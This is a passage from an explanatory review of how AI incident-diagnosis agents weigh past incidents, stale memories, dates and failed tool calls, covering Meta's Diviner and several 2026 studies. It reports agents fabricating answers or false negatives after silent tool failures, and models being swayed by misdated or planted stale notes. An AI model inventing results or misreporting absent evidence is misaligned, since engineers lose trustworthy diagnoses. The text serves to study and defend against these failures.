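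RCACopilot named the right category of cause for about 77% of the test incidents (a micro-F1 score of 0.766). When every category counted equally, the score (macro-F1) was 0.533, so the system did worse on rare causes. Chen and colleagues don't show how much the discount contributed, because they give no score for retrieval without it. They do plot the scores for different values of α and different numbers of retrieved incidents, and report that an α of 0.3 and five incidents worked best. The plotted micro-F1 scores appear to lie between about 0.60 and 0.77, so the two settings together would change the score by at most roughly 0.17.

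Other design choices had clearer effects. Condensing the query results raised the micro-F1 score from 0.689 to 0.766. The team had trained the text-conversion program on its own incidents, and replacing it with a general one from OpenAI lowered the score to 0.257.

The test may also make the discount look more useful than it is. Because the formula uses the absolute gap between dates, an incident two days in the future gets the same discount as one two days in the past. Chen and colleagues used 75% of the incidents for training and 25% for testing, but do not say that they split them by date. If they split them at random, RCACopilot could have retrieved incidents that happened after the alert it was diagnosing. OpsHarness avoided this problem by testing only on later cases.

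### When an old incident should keep its weight

Suppose the payment service's security certificate expires every December, and each year somebody forgets to renew it. Last December's incident report describes this December's failure exactly, but RCACopilot's discount for age would rank it below more recent incidents. A yearly failure is most likely to return about a year after the last one, and the discount cannot represent that because it only lowers an incident's weight over time.

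The discount conflates how likely a cause is to recur with whether the old explanation would still be correct if it did. In Microsoft's email service, a cause was more likely to recur if it had occurred recently. Whether the old explanation would still be correct depends on whether anyone has changed the relevant part of the system.

Retrieval that doesn't discount older incidents has the opposite weakness. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method, which gives GPT-4 similar past incidents, cannot prioritize the newer of two cases when the older one's root cause is out of date.

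Later systems use slower or more varied discounts. *Incident Memory* (2026) sorts records into four classes with half-lives from seven days to five years. *MetaRCA* (2026), which builds a map of causes from past incidents and automated analysis, uses a single rate of 0.005 per day. These rates leave very different weights:

| Scheme and type of record | Half-life | Weight after 20 days | Weight after a year |
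|---|---|---|---|
| RCACopilot, any incident | 2.3 days | 0.2% | Almost 0 |
| *Incident Memory*, notes on one incident | 7 days | 14% | Almost 0 |
| *Incident Memory*, team procedures | 90 days | 86% | 6% |
| *MetaRCA*, all evidence | 139 days | 90% | 16% |
| *Incident Memory*, seasonal patterns | 2 years | 98% | 71% |
| *Incident Memory*, database structure | 5 years | 99% | 87% |

Under the four-class scheme, how quickly the certificate report loses weight depends on its class. As a note on one incident, it loses almost all its weight within two months, while the same lesson recorded as a seasonal pattern keeps 71% of its weight after a year. Fixed rules assign the class when a record enters the system, so a useful lesson inside an ordinary incident note could lose weight along with the rest of the note.

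*MetaRCA* also starts expert-checked incident reports at ten times the weight of statistical findings from automated analysis. If the discount simply multiplies the starting weight, a checked report takes about 460 days to fall to the weight of a new statistical finding.

*Chronofy* (2026) tested discounting older information when retrieving time-sensitive facts. The best discount rate ranged from 0 (no discount) for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events. A learned discount did better than simply preferring the newest information in every experiment.

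SDO compares each new version of the application's code with the version it last summarised. If a change removes or renames something that a playbook mentions, SDO marks the playbook for review. It doesn't discount playbooks by age or delete them for lack of use. Li and colleagues argue that a playbook needed once a year is the one an agent would find hardest to work out again.

Under this method, whether a record is current depends on changes in the system rather than the record's age, but the method detects only changes in the application's own code and configuration files. If an outside payment company changes how its service works, those files may stay the same and the playbook will look current. The agent would then have to discover the problem when it checks the playbook against the live system.

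## Past incidents as hypotheses only: Meta's Diviner

SDO's agent checks an old playbook against the live system before using it. Diviner, a diagnostic agent that Meta runs on the infrastructure behind its recommendations and rankings, must make such a check before reaching any conclusion. A past incident may suggest a cause or a test, but only evidence from the current incident can support a finding (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, *Diviner*, 2026). Diviner has worked on several thousand incidents and runs several thousand investigations a month in response to alerts. It only advises engineers, who decide on repairs.

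Evidence from the current incident includes slightly more than live evidence. A log entry from ten minutes before the investigation began is historical evidence as defined here, but Diviner can use it if it comes from the right program and falls within the period of the incident. A report on a similar past failure can never support a finding, however closely it matches the current one.

### The path recurred and the cause did not

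Ghosh and colleagues illustrate the rule with real incidents that looked alike at first. Programs that run machine-learning models suddenly rejected more requests, and their processes kept terminating. The cause could be a failure in an upstream program, a test or a surge in traffic, a software or configuration change, or requests in a form the program couldn't handle.

Engineers could reuse what they knew about the route requests took, the upstream causes they usually suspected and the checks they used to distinguish between them. But the root cause, the affected service, the recent changes and the source of the traffic varied from one incident to the next.

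The engineers also had to judge how much each observation proved. A software change just before the trouble began made one explanation more likely without proving it. If they reversed the change and the service stayed broken, that change was probably not the only thing wrong. Experts wrote down these checks for Diviner and added missing ones after each incident. After several rounds, Diviner could find the upstream source of new incidents within minutes.

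The steps of an old investigation don't always help either. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026), a collection of recorded faults for testing agents, gave three models successful past investigations of incidents with similar symptoms. The average share of correct diagnoses rose from 70% to 79% on a web shop but fell from 58% to 56% on a larger ticket-booking system. One likely reason is that the old investigation may leave out a check the new incident needs. Diviner's agent can add or drop checks as results come in, but those changes apply only to the current incident until a person reviews them.

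### How a report becomes a precedent

An incident report mixes what engineers saw at the time with what they concluded later. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a full report can distract an agent with irrelevant details and bias it towards the cause of the earlier incident. Diviner therefore reduces each reviewed report to a failure signature, which briefly summarizes the circumstances, symptoms, cause and repair, along with the evidence that distinguished that cause from others.

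The system then writes four texts about the incident, one each for the circumstances, symptoms, cause and repair. Like RCACopilot, Diviner compares texts by converting them into lists of numbers, but it has a separate search index for each kind of text.

The separation matters because an agent at the start of an incident knows the symptoms but not the cause. Suppose two past incidents had the same symptoms, but a memory leak caused one and oversized requests caused the other. A search of the symptom index can return both, so the agent has two possible causes to distinguish between. In a single index of full reports, a long account of one repair could outweigh the symptoms and make that incident rank lower in the results.

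Retrieval and checking then work as follows:

1. Diviner publishes the signatures and indexes together as a snapshot, with a version number and a cutoff date for the incidents it includes.
2. When an alert arrives, the investigation uses one snapshot throughout, so later corrections can't silently change what the agent has read.
3. Diviner searches the indexes using the alert, the early symptoms, the affected services and the time of the incident.
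4. It merges the results and filters or reorders them by facts such as the service, the type of failure and the owner.
5. The agent receives a few signatures, each with the reasons for the match and the snapshot's cutoff date.
6. The agent tests the suggested causes with live tools.

The cutoff date also makes fair tests possible. To test Diviner on an incident from June, researchers use a snapshot from before that incident. Otherwise the search could return the incident's own report, which contains the answer.

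A snapshot with a recent cutoff date can still contain outdated precedents, such as a signature for a program that its team has since rewritten. Ghosh and colleagues don't describe a discount for age like RCACopilot's. Reviewers can withdraw misleading signatures, and the live check has to catch any they miss.

Earlier systems gave precedents a larger role. *ESRO* (2023) combined live alerts with past outage reports to retrieve likely causes and repairs. In one example, it ranked an outage from two years earlier as the closest match because the alerts and symptoms were similar. A version mismatch between a service and the components it communicated with had caused the old outage. Under Diviner's rule, that precedent would be a reason to compare the versions running now.

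### When a query counts as evidence

Diviner keeps evidence separate from the agent's own writing. For each observation, it records the source, the scope (such as the program and region), the time range, the outcome of the tool call and the procedure that requested it. The agent marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved and links it to these records. The agent cannot cite its own earlier summary as evidence.

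The outcome of the tool call determines what the agent may conclude:

| Outcome | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Data returned | An observation, if the source and scope are right |
| Valid empty result | Possible evidence of absence, but only within the scope searched |
| Invalid or denied request | Nothing about the fault; the agent should correct the request or report the missing permission |
| Timeout, rate limit or failure of the queried service | Nothing about the fault; the failure stays on record |

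A failed query is not evidence that a symptom is absent, because the search didn't finish. Suppose an agent estimates a 50% chance that an upstream program is producing errors. A working log search comes back empty for 95% of healthy programs and 5% of faulty ones, so a valid empty result lowers the chance to 5%. If the search times out but the agent records "no errors found", it will also lower its estimate to 5%, without justification.

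The timeout may even be evidence of a fault, because a struggling system can slow down the tools that query it. If this search times out for 2% of healthy programs and 10% of faulty ones, a timeout raises the chance of a fault from 50% to 83%. Diviner keeps the failed call on record, and the agent can investigate why it failed, but Diviner does not infer from the timeout that a fault is more likely.

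The same rule would have helped HolmesGPT, which treated a missing command as evidence that the checkout was down. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a proposal for specifying what agents may do, describes the opposite error, where an agent reports "no outage" because it can't reach the telemetry. The proposal also gives stale evidence its own status, whereas Diviner relies on the recorded time range.

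These categories depend on tools reporting their own failures. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) calls a timeout or an error message a signalled failure. In an unsignalled failure, the tool reports success but returns empty, truncated or corrupted content. Whether the failure was signalled accounted for almost all the variation in the tested models' behaviour.

*SilentProbe* (2026) describes a failure that produced no error. Agents searched a database for people in "information security", but the database used the label "it" and returned no rows. Only 11 of the 94 runs that ended with no rows included another try with a different term, and none of those tries succeeded. Such silent failures led to a false negative in 41% of cases and an invented figure in 12%. Diviner checks the form of each request before sending it, but it could still record a search like this as a valid empty result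 unless that check includes a list of accepted labels.

Ghosh and colleagues list partial results as a separate outcome in one passage but omit them from their table of outcomes, which splits failures into two kinds instead. The omission matters because agents seem to handle partial data badly. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), partial data was the main source of made-up answers. After an outright refusal, such as a permission error, agents made up answers only 11 to 15% of the time. A cautious agent can use the rows in a partial result but should conclude nothing from the missing ones.

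Clear labels alone may not change what a model does. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed the answers to hundreds of questions from a search index and made the search tool return a message that it had found nothing reliable. Three smaller models declined to answer 24% of these questions on average with an ordinary search tool, and 84% with the explicit message. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 declined only 3% even with the message, because they answered from memory.

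The questions were about facts in Wikipedia, and these two models answered 39% of them correctly from memory. But a model's memory can't contain the current state of a running system, so Diviner enforces part of its rule in software, which admits only tool results to the evidence record.

### Stale results and recycled conclusions

A tool result can also go stale during an investigation. Many systems cache results, storing the answer to a query and reusing it when the query is repeated. This saves time and reduces the load on monitoring systems, but *ToolCaching* (2026) notes that some answers remain valid for weeks and others expire within seconds. Diviner doesn't cache tool results by default because old telemetry can become false evidence.

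Suppose an agent reads at 14:05 that a service is rejecting 8% of requests. Engineers roll back a faulty release at 14:10, and the service recovers. At 14:12 the agent repeats its query, and a cache returns the reading from 14:05. The agent treats this reading as an observation from 14:12, so it wrongly concludes that the rollback failed and lowers its confidence in the right cause.

Meta deliberately uses old results when it tests changes to Diviner. In a point-in-time replay, Diviner reinvestigates a past incident using the original alert, the saved responses from its tools, and the versions of its procedures and precedents from that time. Meta hides the incident report from Diviner because it contains conclusions engineers reached later. Running the old and new versions of a procedure on the same saved evidence shows whether the change helps.

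A replay can't supply evidence that nobody saved, or reproduce the delays and permission errors of a live incident. Meta therefore uses replays to compare versions, and a procedure's owner must approve any change. More than 100 rounds of updates have produced about 30 proposals for new procedures. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge they haven't yet shown that the updates improve later investigations.

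Old conclusions can also reach an agent as fresh data. Gaikwad and Pandey (2026), in *The Abstention Protocol*, describe this happening in CoreSec, which diagnoses network faults in Microsoft's Azure cloud. CoreSec would identify a particular switch as the cause of an incident. An incident database stored that diagnosis, and a neighbouring service used the database to summarise the network's health. When the next incident came, CoreSec read the summary as evidence against the same switch. In some cases, this loop hid unrelated failures for hours.

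The team removed these summaries from CoreSec's evidence. CoreSec also ignores data older than a limit set for each source, and a check makes no accusation if a source it depends on has no recent data. When no check has enough evidence, CoreSec gives no diagnosis, which now happens in 1.5% of incidents. Missing telemetry explains about 60% of these cases. False accusations fell from 18–22% under the previous system to below 1%. That improvement reflects the whole redesign, and the engineers who recorded the true causes could see CoreSec's answers.

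Diviner's evidence record might not prevent such a loop. A health summary is data from a live tool, with a recent date and the right scope, even when it repeats an old diagnosis. Somebody has to trace how the neighbouring service produced the summary to discover the repetition.

### A precedent that points to the wrong cause

The following incident is invented, but it follows Diviner's steps. At 14:00, an alert shows that a ranking program is rejecting 8% of its requests and that its processes keep restarting. Diviner's main agent, the Lead, retrieves a plan of checks that experts wrote for this kind of alert.

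It also retrieves a precedent from March, when a new release of the same program leaked memory and engineers rolled it back. The failure signature was that only copies running the new release had restarted. Another release went out today at 13:20, so the precedent looks like a good match.

The actual cause is another team's experiment, which tripled the number of items in each request at 13:48. The ranking program now runs out of memory when it handles these requests.

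The Lead lists three hypotheses: a faulty release, a rise in traffic and oversized requests. It assigns each check to a worker, an agent that receives one question and the tools to answer it. The evidence record develops like this:

| Time | Query | Period covered | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02 | Recent releases | 12:00–14:00 | Data: a release at 13:20, now on half the copies | Faulty release unresolved |
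| 14:03 | Number of requests | 13:00–14:00 | Data: normal | Rise in traffic refuted |
| 14:04 | Items per request | 13:00–14:00 | Timeout | Oversized requests unresolved |
| 14:08 | Restarts on each release | 13:45–14:08 | Data: the same rate on both | Faulty release refuted |
| 14:10 | Items per request, second attempt | 13:40–14:00 | Data: about 300 until 13:48, then 900 | Oversized requests supported |

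At 14:06, after the first three results, the Lead proposes that the release is to blame, citing its timing and the precedent. Diviner's Review Agent compares every proposed conclusion with the evidence record, including conflicting results and unfinished tests. It finds that the timing fits a faulty release but doesn't prove one, and that the precedent isn't evidence about today. It sends the claim back and asks whether copies on the old release are restarting too.

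The query at 14:08 shows that they are, which rules out the release as the cause. The March incident had suggested the wrong cause, but its signature also included the test that ruled that cause out.

The timeout at 14:04 could have done more damage than the precedent. If the Lead had taken it to mean that there were no oversized requests, it would have ruled out the true cause. Because the Lead left the hypothesis unresolved, it tried again with a shorter period and got an answer.

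The Lead now proposes that oversized requests from one upstream program are exhausting the memory, and the Review Agent accepts this. If no tool gives the Lead access to the experiment history, it reports that the reason for the larger requests is still unknown. If the evidence had still been incomplete when time ran out, Diviner would have returned a partial assessment with the next test to run.

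The Review Agent can check a claim only against the evidence the workers collected, and a worker can run the wrong query or misread a valid result. In one case from *Cloud-OpsBench*, an agent tested a connection on the wrong port and mistook the resulting refusal for a symptom of the fault. Diviner's record of each query would let a person find this mistake but wouldn't prevent it.

Engineers seem to care about being able to check the evidence. In *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, Mitra (2026), a co-author of the Diviner paper, describes an investigation agent at Meta but does not name it. Engineers learned to ignore the agent's first version, which made confident recommendations on incomplete evidence. The team then required every conclusion to trace back to a specific query and its result. Mitra says this one change transformed adoption.

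### How well Diviner works

After an incident, another language model compares Diviner's investigation with the cause that engineers established and gives it three separate scores. The first is for naming the exact cause. The second is for useful direction, which means narrowing the search to the right part of the system or the right kind of failure. The third is for groundedness, which means how well the claims and each step of the investigation follow from valid evidence. Treating a failed query as a negative result or mixing up time ranges lowers the groundedness score.

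Diviner named the exact cause in 45% of the scored cases and gave a useful direction in 60%. Its groundedness score averaged 80%, which doesn't mean that 80% of the reports were free of unsupported claims. Two experts scored a sample of cases to check the model's judgments, but Ghosh and colleagues don't report how closely the scores agreed.

Diviner named the exact cause of 55% of infrastructure, hardware and network faults, compared with 25% of faults from experiments. Ghosh and colleagues attribute much of this gap to missing data, such as a history of which users were in which experiment. Groundedness was between 61% and 74% in seven of the eight categories and 80% in the other, which is hard to reconcile with an overall average of 80%. The category figures and the overall average may cover different investigations.

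Among teams that had written their own procedures for Diviner, incidents in which engineers had its help took about 52% less time from detection to mitigation (95% confidence interval 46 to 58%). Mitra reports a similar drop in the median, from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. Both comparisons are observational, so the differences may partly reflect the type of incident, better monitoring or more staff.

Teams that had not written their own procedures saw a reduction of only 0 to 10%. If Diviner applied the same evidence rule for these teams, the rule alone can't explain most of the gain. The written procedures could explain it, but so could other differences between the teams.

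A controlled comparison gives better evidence. The researchers ran a generic Claude agent and several versions of Diviner on the same past incidents, with saved tool responses where they had them. The average scores were:

| | Exact cause | Useful direction | Groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic agent on Claude | about 19% | about 39% | about 68% |
| Diviner on Claude | 30% | 44% | 65% |
| Diviner on Codex | 31% | 47% | 74% |
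| Diviner as Meta runs it | 35% | 48% | 79% |

With the model held fixed, Diviner scored 11 points higher than the generic agent on exact causes (95% interval 3 to 20) and took about half the time. The differences in useful direction and groundedness were small enough to be due to chance. The version that Meta runs scored 11 points higher than the generic agent on groundedness, but the comparison doesn't isolate why, and a different model could be part of the reason.

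Surprisingly, groundedness did not improve, even though that score covers the errors that the evidence rule should prevent. Claude may already have avoided most of these errors without Diviner, or Diviner may have prevented some while its longer list of hypotheses and checks created others.

### The evidence rule on its own

Ghosh and colleagues compared the complete Diviner system with a generic agent that lacked the rule against citing past incidents as evidence. That agent also lacked the experts' procedures, the precedents, the team of workers and the Review Agent. Any of these differences could have produced the gain in finding exact causes. Nobody has run Diviner with only that rule removed.

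The rule may also have a drawback, because it keeps how often each cause has occurred out of the conclusion. Suppose live evidence has eliminated all but two causes and fits both equally well. If one of them caused nine of the last ten such incidents, and the system hasn't changed, there is about a 90% chance that it caused this one too, but Diviner's rule would leave the choice between them unresolved.

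That is a small loss if another test takes two minutes. If no test can distinguish the two causes and the repair is safe to try, an engineer would want to know about the 90%. Diviner can use past incidents to decide what to test, but its scoring gives no credit to a direction without current evidence.

A simpler design would show a model the past incidents and tell it not to rely on their conclusions. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested such an instruction on borderline refund and insurance requests. They gave DeepSeek V4.1 Flash the written policy, a request and three very similar past cases. Changing only the recorded decisions in those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised the approval rate by 39 percentage points.

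When the researchers told the model to ignore the recorded decisions and judge only by the policy and the facts, the effect shrank to 29 points. Warning the model that the records might be wrong reduced it somewhat more, to 22 points. Three of the six Claude and GPT models also followed the old decisions. The researchers found no such effect in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

Even without their decisions, the past cases still influenced the models. All six Claude and GPT models approved requests 13 to 41 points less often when the facts of the past cases clearly deserved approval than when they deserved denial. A weak complaint about hot water, for example, may look weaker beside a case with no water at all. If diagnosis works the same way, deleting the cause from a failure signature would not stop the remaining symptoms from influencing the agent. But the models in this experiment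 had to decide from a short list of facts, whereas a diagnostic agent can run another query.

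## How dates, labels and sources sway models: the Memory Trust Gap experiment

In the refund experiment, telling a model to ignore old decisions only partly worked. To prevent this kind of error, designers need to know which features of an old record lead a model to follow it. *STALE* (2026), a benchmark of memories that later events invalidate, had already shown that agents act on outdated information. In *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026), Hu and Ramachandran of the payment company PayPal varied the date, label, source and position of an outdated note and measured how often a model acted on it. They tested four Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

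### Four versions of a room booking

In one scenario, a model has to choose the room for a meeting. The right answer is always Room B, but the model's stored memory takes one of four forms:

| Condition | Stored memory |
|---|---|
| No memory | Nothing |
| Clean | "meeting in Room B" |
| Stale | "meeting in Room A" |
| Explicit conflict | Both "Room A" and "Room B" |

The experiment has two suites of 150 scenarios each. In the Benefit suite, the model needs the stored fact to answer, as when a user asks it to book "my usual airline". In the Safety suite, the prompt always includes the correct value as well, for example in a dated calendar entry under the heading "current context". Each question has three possible answers, so guessing is right about a third of the time. Hu and Ramachandran rotated the order of the answers so that a tendency to pick the first one couldn't affect the results.

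The experiment has two measures. Stale-value reliance is the share of answers that use the outdated value. The change in accuracy is the model's accuracy with the memory minus its accuracy without any memory. The two can differ greatly. In the Benefit suite, a model without a memory can only guess, so even following a stale note every time lowers its accuracy by only about 35 percentage points. In the Safety suite, a model that would otherwise be right every time can lose 100 points.

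### Plainly old notes and notes that look new

In the Benefit suite, the smallest model used the stale value 92% of the time and the others 99 to 100%. Accuracy fell by 33 to 37 points, to almost zero. Hu and Ramachandran's term for this, over-trust, seems too harsh, because the note was all the models had on the airline. With no current value to compare it with, using it was the sensible choice. A careful assistant might have asked the user, but the test required one of the three answers.

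When the memory held both values, the two smaller models chose the outdated one half the time, while the two larger models almost never did.

The Safety suite is a better test because the correct value is always in the prompt. A plain stale note misled the smallest model 19% of the time and the other three practically never. Hu and Ramachandran then made the note look more plausible in three steps, for instance by giving it a newer date than the calendar entry. Stale-value reliance changed as follows:

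| Model | Plain stale note | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

Without any memory, the largest model answered every question correctly. At the strongest setting, it followed the stale note every time, so its accuracy dropped to zero. The smallest model, which had been the only one to follow the plain note, followed the note least often at that setting.

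### Separating the four features

To find out which features mattered, Hu and Ramachandran switched four features on or off and tested all 16 combinations on every scenario in the Safety suite. A feature's effect is the average reliance in the eight combinations where it is on, minus the average in the eight where it is off. An effect of +0.26 means the model used the stale value 26 percentage points more often with the feature on.

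| Change to the stale note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label: remove the heading that marks it as notes | +0.23 | +0.39 | +0.30 | +0.32 |
| Date: newer than the current value instead of older | +0.26 | +0.15 | +0.52 | +0.56 |
| Source: official-sounding instead of plain | +0.13 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.14 |
| Position: first instead of last | +0.22 | −0.01 | −0.14 | −0.11 |

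A newer date had by far the greatest effect on the two largest models. Removing the label increased reliance on the note at every model size, so keeping stored notes under their own heading is a simple safeguard. Putting the note first increased reliance on it in the smallest model but reduced it in the two largest.

The researchers repeated the test on three Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The date effect was again small in the smallest model (+0.06) and large in the other two (+0.53 and +0.41). Putting the note first reduced reliance in the two larger models and had no clear effect in the smallest, so the reversal may be specific to Qwen3.

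Reliance on the note jumped as soon as its date was one day newer than that of the current value, and wider gaps made little further difference. In a separate check, the larger models read the dates correctly, so they weren't mistaken about which was later. They seem to have used the dates only to put the two items in order, without accounting for how much could have changed in a day.

Restoring the label removed the jump in this part of the experiment, but it can't have removed it in every combination. The largest model's date effect of 0.56 is an average over notes with and without the label. If the effect were zero with the label, it would have to be 1.12 without it, which is impossible because a share of answers can't rise by more than 1.

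Labeling the stale notes as memories did not make them especially persuasive. Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong value as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed it 31%, 62% and 22% of the time respectively, and the largest less than 4% of the time in each form. Undated memories can also mislead newer models. When *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's accuracy fell from 56% to 40%.

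### Why the source seemed to matter so little

The source, which the Admiralty code grades with a letter, had a weak average effect on all four Qwen3 models. That average may understate its importance, because a newer date could determine a model's answer regardless of the source. Among notes with neutral dates, Hu and Ramachandran found a small source effect that increased with model size.

Sources have a clearer effect when there are no dates. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of conflicting but equally plausible facts about invented people, organisations and places, and measured how naming the sources changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models preferred both governments and newspapers to private individuals and social media users.

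Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse models' preference for more credible sources. Schuster and colleagues trained models to resist repetition, which cut its effect by up to 79% while preserving most of the models' original preferences. This is another reason for an agent to trace copies of a claim to their origin before a model reads them.

### When trusting the newer date is reasonable

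When two honest records disagree about something that changes, the later one is usually more reliable, so the models may have applied a sensible rule to a false date. How well the rule works depends on how often notes have misleading dates.

Suppose a meeting changes rooms overnight 10% of the time. Monday's calendar entry gives Room B, and a note dated Tuesday gives Room A. If 2% of such notes repeat an old booking, the disagreement has two main explanations. Either the meeting moved and the note is right (10% × 98% = 9.8%), or the meeting stayed in Room B and the note repeats an old booking (90% × 2% = 1.8%). The note is then right about 84% of the time. If 20% of notes repeat old bookings, these figures become 8% and 18%, and the note is right only about 31% of the time.

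In the experiment, whenever a note disagreed with the calendar, the note was wrong. The models' only evidence of this was the heading that presented the calendar entry as current. The experiment therefore shows that a false date can mislead a model, but not that the model would do better by ignoring dates.

The right weight for a newer date also depends on how fast the fact changes. Suppose an agent finds at 14:03 that the payment program uses database B, and then reads a note dated 14:10 that names database A. If the program switches databases once every three years on average, the chance of a switch in those seven minutes is about 1 in 225,000. If one note in 100 names an outdated database, an outdated note is more than 2,000 times as likely as a switch. But a fault that usually lasts half an hour could easily start or end within seven minutes, so the later date should count for more. A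 model that favors the later record equally in both cases isn't accounting for how fast each fact changes.

Unlike the test models, a diagnostic agent knows when it took its own reading. Historical evidence should never have a later observation time than that reading. If a note that seems old has a later date, a clock may be wrong, the date may show when a program copied the note, or somebody may have written the note during the investigation with new information. In any of these cases, the agent can check by taking the reading again.

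### Dates that describe the copy

The problem is common because many records carry the date they were written or collected. *Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a model sees both kinds of date. The researchers gave five open models two versions of a Wikipedia page and asked about a day when the newer version already existed. Each version came with its edit time and the date a program had collected it.

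In one example, a version from August 2024 listed the ice hockey player Jordan Harris with the Columbus Blue Jackets, and one from July 2025 listed him with the Boston Bruins. The question was about 16 July 2025. The researchers gave one version a collection date of 16 July and the other 17 July, then swapped the two dates. The texts, edit times and question stayed the same, so the swap should have made no difference.

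Across 595 pages, accuracy was 38 to 51 points lower when the older version had the collection date that matched the question. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy fell from 77% to 28%. On a separate set of 128 pages, models still lost 38 to 51 points when told not to choose by collection date. Losses exceeded 90 points with invented facts, so the effect doesn't require models to remember the old answers.

In both tests, the version that misled the models had a collection date matching the day in the question. That date was the earlier of the two in the main test. It was the later one when Oh and colleagues instead used the question day and the day before it, so the models weren't simply choosing the latest date. Swapping dates that were months away from the question day changed accuracy by at most about 6 points.

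A diagnostic agent could make the same mistake when a delayed log entry arrives just as an alert fires. Showing the entry's observation time beside its record time might not prevent this, since the models in this test could see the edit times.

A document with an old date can also contain new information. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (2026) describes a missile-tracking page that first appeared in 2017 but included launches up to 2023. A search engine with a 2021 cutoff returned it. An agent that judged this page by its publication date would treat six years of updates as information from 2017. Runbooks that engineers edit over several years can have the same problem.

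### Do models prefer text just because it looks recent?

A newer date can also sway models when the sources don't conflict. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, asked seven models to rank 100 search results, then added invented publication dates and asked again. They dated the first result 1926, the next 1927, and so on up to 2025 for the last. In the second ranking, the average date of the top ten was 0.8 to 4.8 years newer, depending on the model and the set of questions.

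Part of that shift would have happened without any preference for recent text. The top ten began with the ten oldest dates, so moving any other result into it would have made its average date newer. The next ten results are better evidence because their average could have moved either way. That average also became newer for every model, although some changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

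The researchers also gave four models pairs of passages that people had judged equally relevant. They dated each model's preferred passage to 1980 and the other to 2025. Llama-3-8B then changed its choice in 25% of pairs, Llama-3-70B in 21%, Qwen2.5-7B in 12% and Qwen2.5-72B in 9%.

Larger models were less sensitive to dates here, whereas the larger Qwen3 models were more sensitive in the room-booking test. The tasks may explain the difference. A passage's relevance usually doesn't depend on its date, so a good model should ignore the date. But when two notes name different rooms, the date may be the best available clue, so a better model will use it more.

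### Adding metadata or settling the conflict first

Hu and Ramachandran compared three ways of presenting a conflict. The raw version included both values without marking either one. The metadata version added each item's source and timestamp. In the third version, the researchers resolved the conflict before the model saw it by removing the stale item. Accuracy was as follows:

| Model | Raw conflict | With metadata | Stale item removed |
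|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| 1.7 billion | 43% | 72% | 100% |
| 4 billion | 37% | 90% | 100% |
| 8 billion | 41% | 95% | 100% |

Metadata helped every model and brought the two larger ones to at least 90%. But it has to be accurate, since a newer date on the stale note did the most damage in the earlier test. It also has to stay attached when notes are rewritten. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) tests what happens when a system condenses its notes and keeps a claim but drops the conditions attached to its source. A later model that uses the claim then can't tell whether the source had the authority to support that use.

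When the stale note was dated one day newer than the current item, marking the current item as authoritative lowered reliance on the note by 42 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 33 points for the 8-billion-parameter model, but hardly helped the two smaller models. Instructing the models to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes increased reliance on the stale note, possibly because that note appeared to be the newest and the instruction could therefore favor the wrong answer.

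Stating when a record stopped applying may be more useful than giving its date. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official guidance had changed. For 50 of them, they showed models the old guidance and changed only the date of the question, from before the change to after it. The dates alone had little effect on the answers. When they told the models when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly in all 50 cases and Llama-3.1-70B in at least 47. A runbook would therefore record that a procedure applied only until the program moved to a new database, as well as the date the procedure was written.

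Removing the stale item gave the best results, but the researchers already knew which item was stale, so the figures show what removal would achieve if the stale item were always identified correctly. A separate experiment also supports removal. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models the newest version of a fact together with three unrelated statements, and both answered all 74 questions correctly. When an obsolete version replaced one of the unrelated statements, accuracy fell to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and 88% for Qwen3-14B, although the prompt explained that higher-numbered statements were newer.

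The obsolete facts in that test often matched real-world knowledge, while the newer ones were invented. For example, one statement named Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one named Thomas Kyd. Some of the errors may therefore come from the old answer's familiarity rather than its presence in the prompt.

In a working system, software has to decide which item to remove. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, split the task into two steps. First, a model lists every retrieved statement that could answer the question, with its version number. Then the system chooses the statement with the highest number. With GPT-4o-mini, accuracy averaged 67% when the model answered directly, 76% when it listed the statements and then chose one, and 78% when ordinary code made the choice. Most of the gain came with the separate list,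 although direct answering and the list version also differed in other settings. On chat histories with dates instead of version numbers, the method did no better than answering directly (26 of 45 correct, compared with 29).

Code that always picks the newest date would also choose the misdated note in the room-booking test every time. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compares a different set of fixed rules with a store that always keeps the last entry. The rules reduced incorrect overwrites by 68% on one test and 45% on another, but they settled fewer conflicts. Leaving a conflict unsettled is often acceptable in a diagnosis, because it can lead to another measurement.

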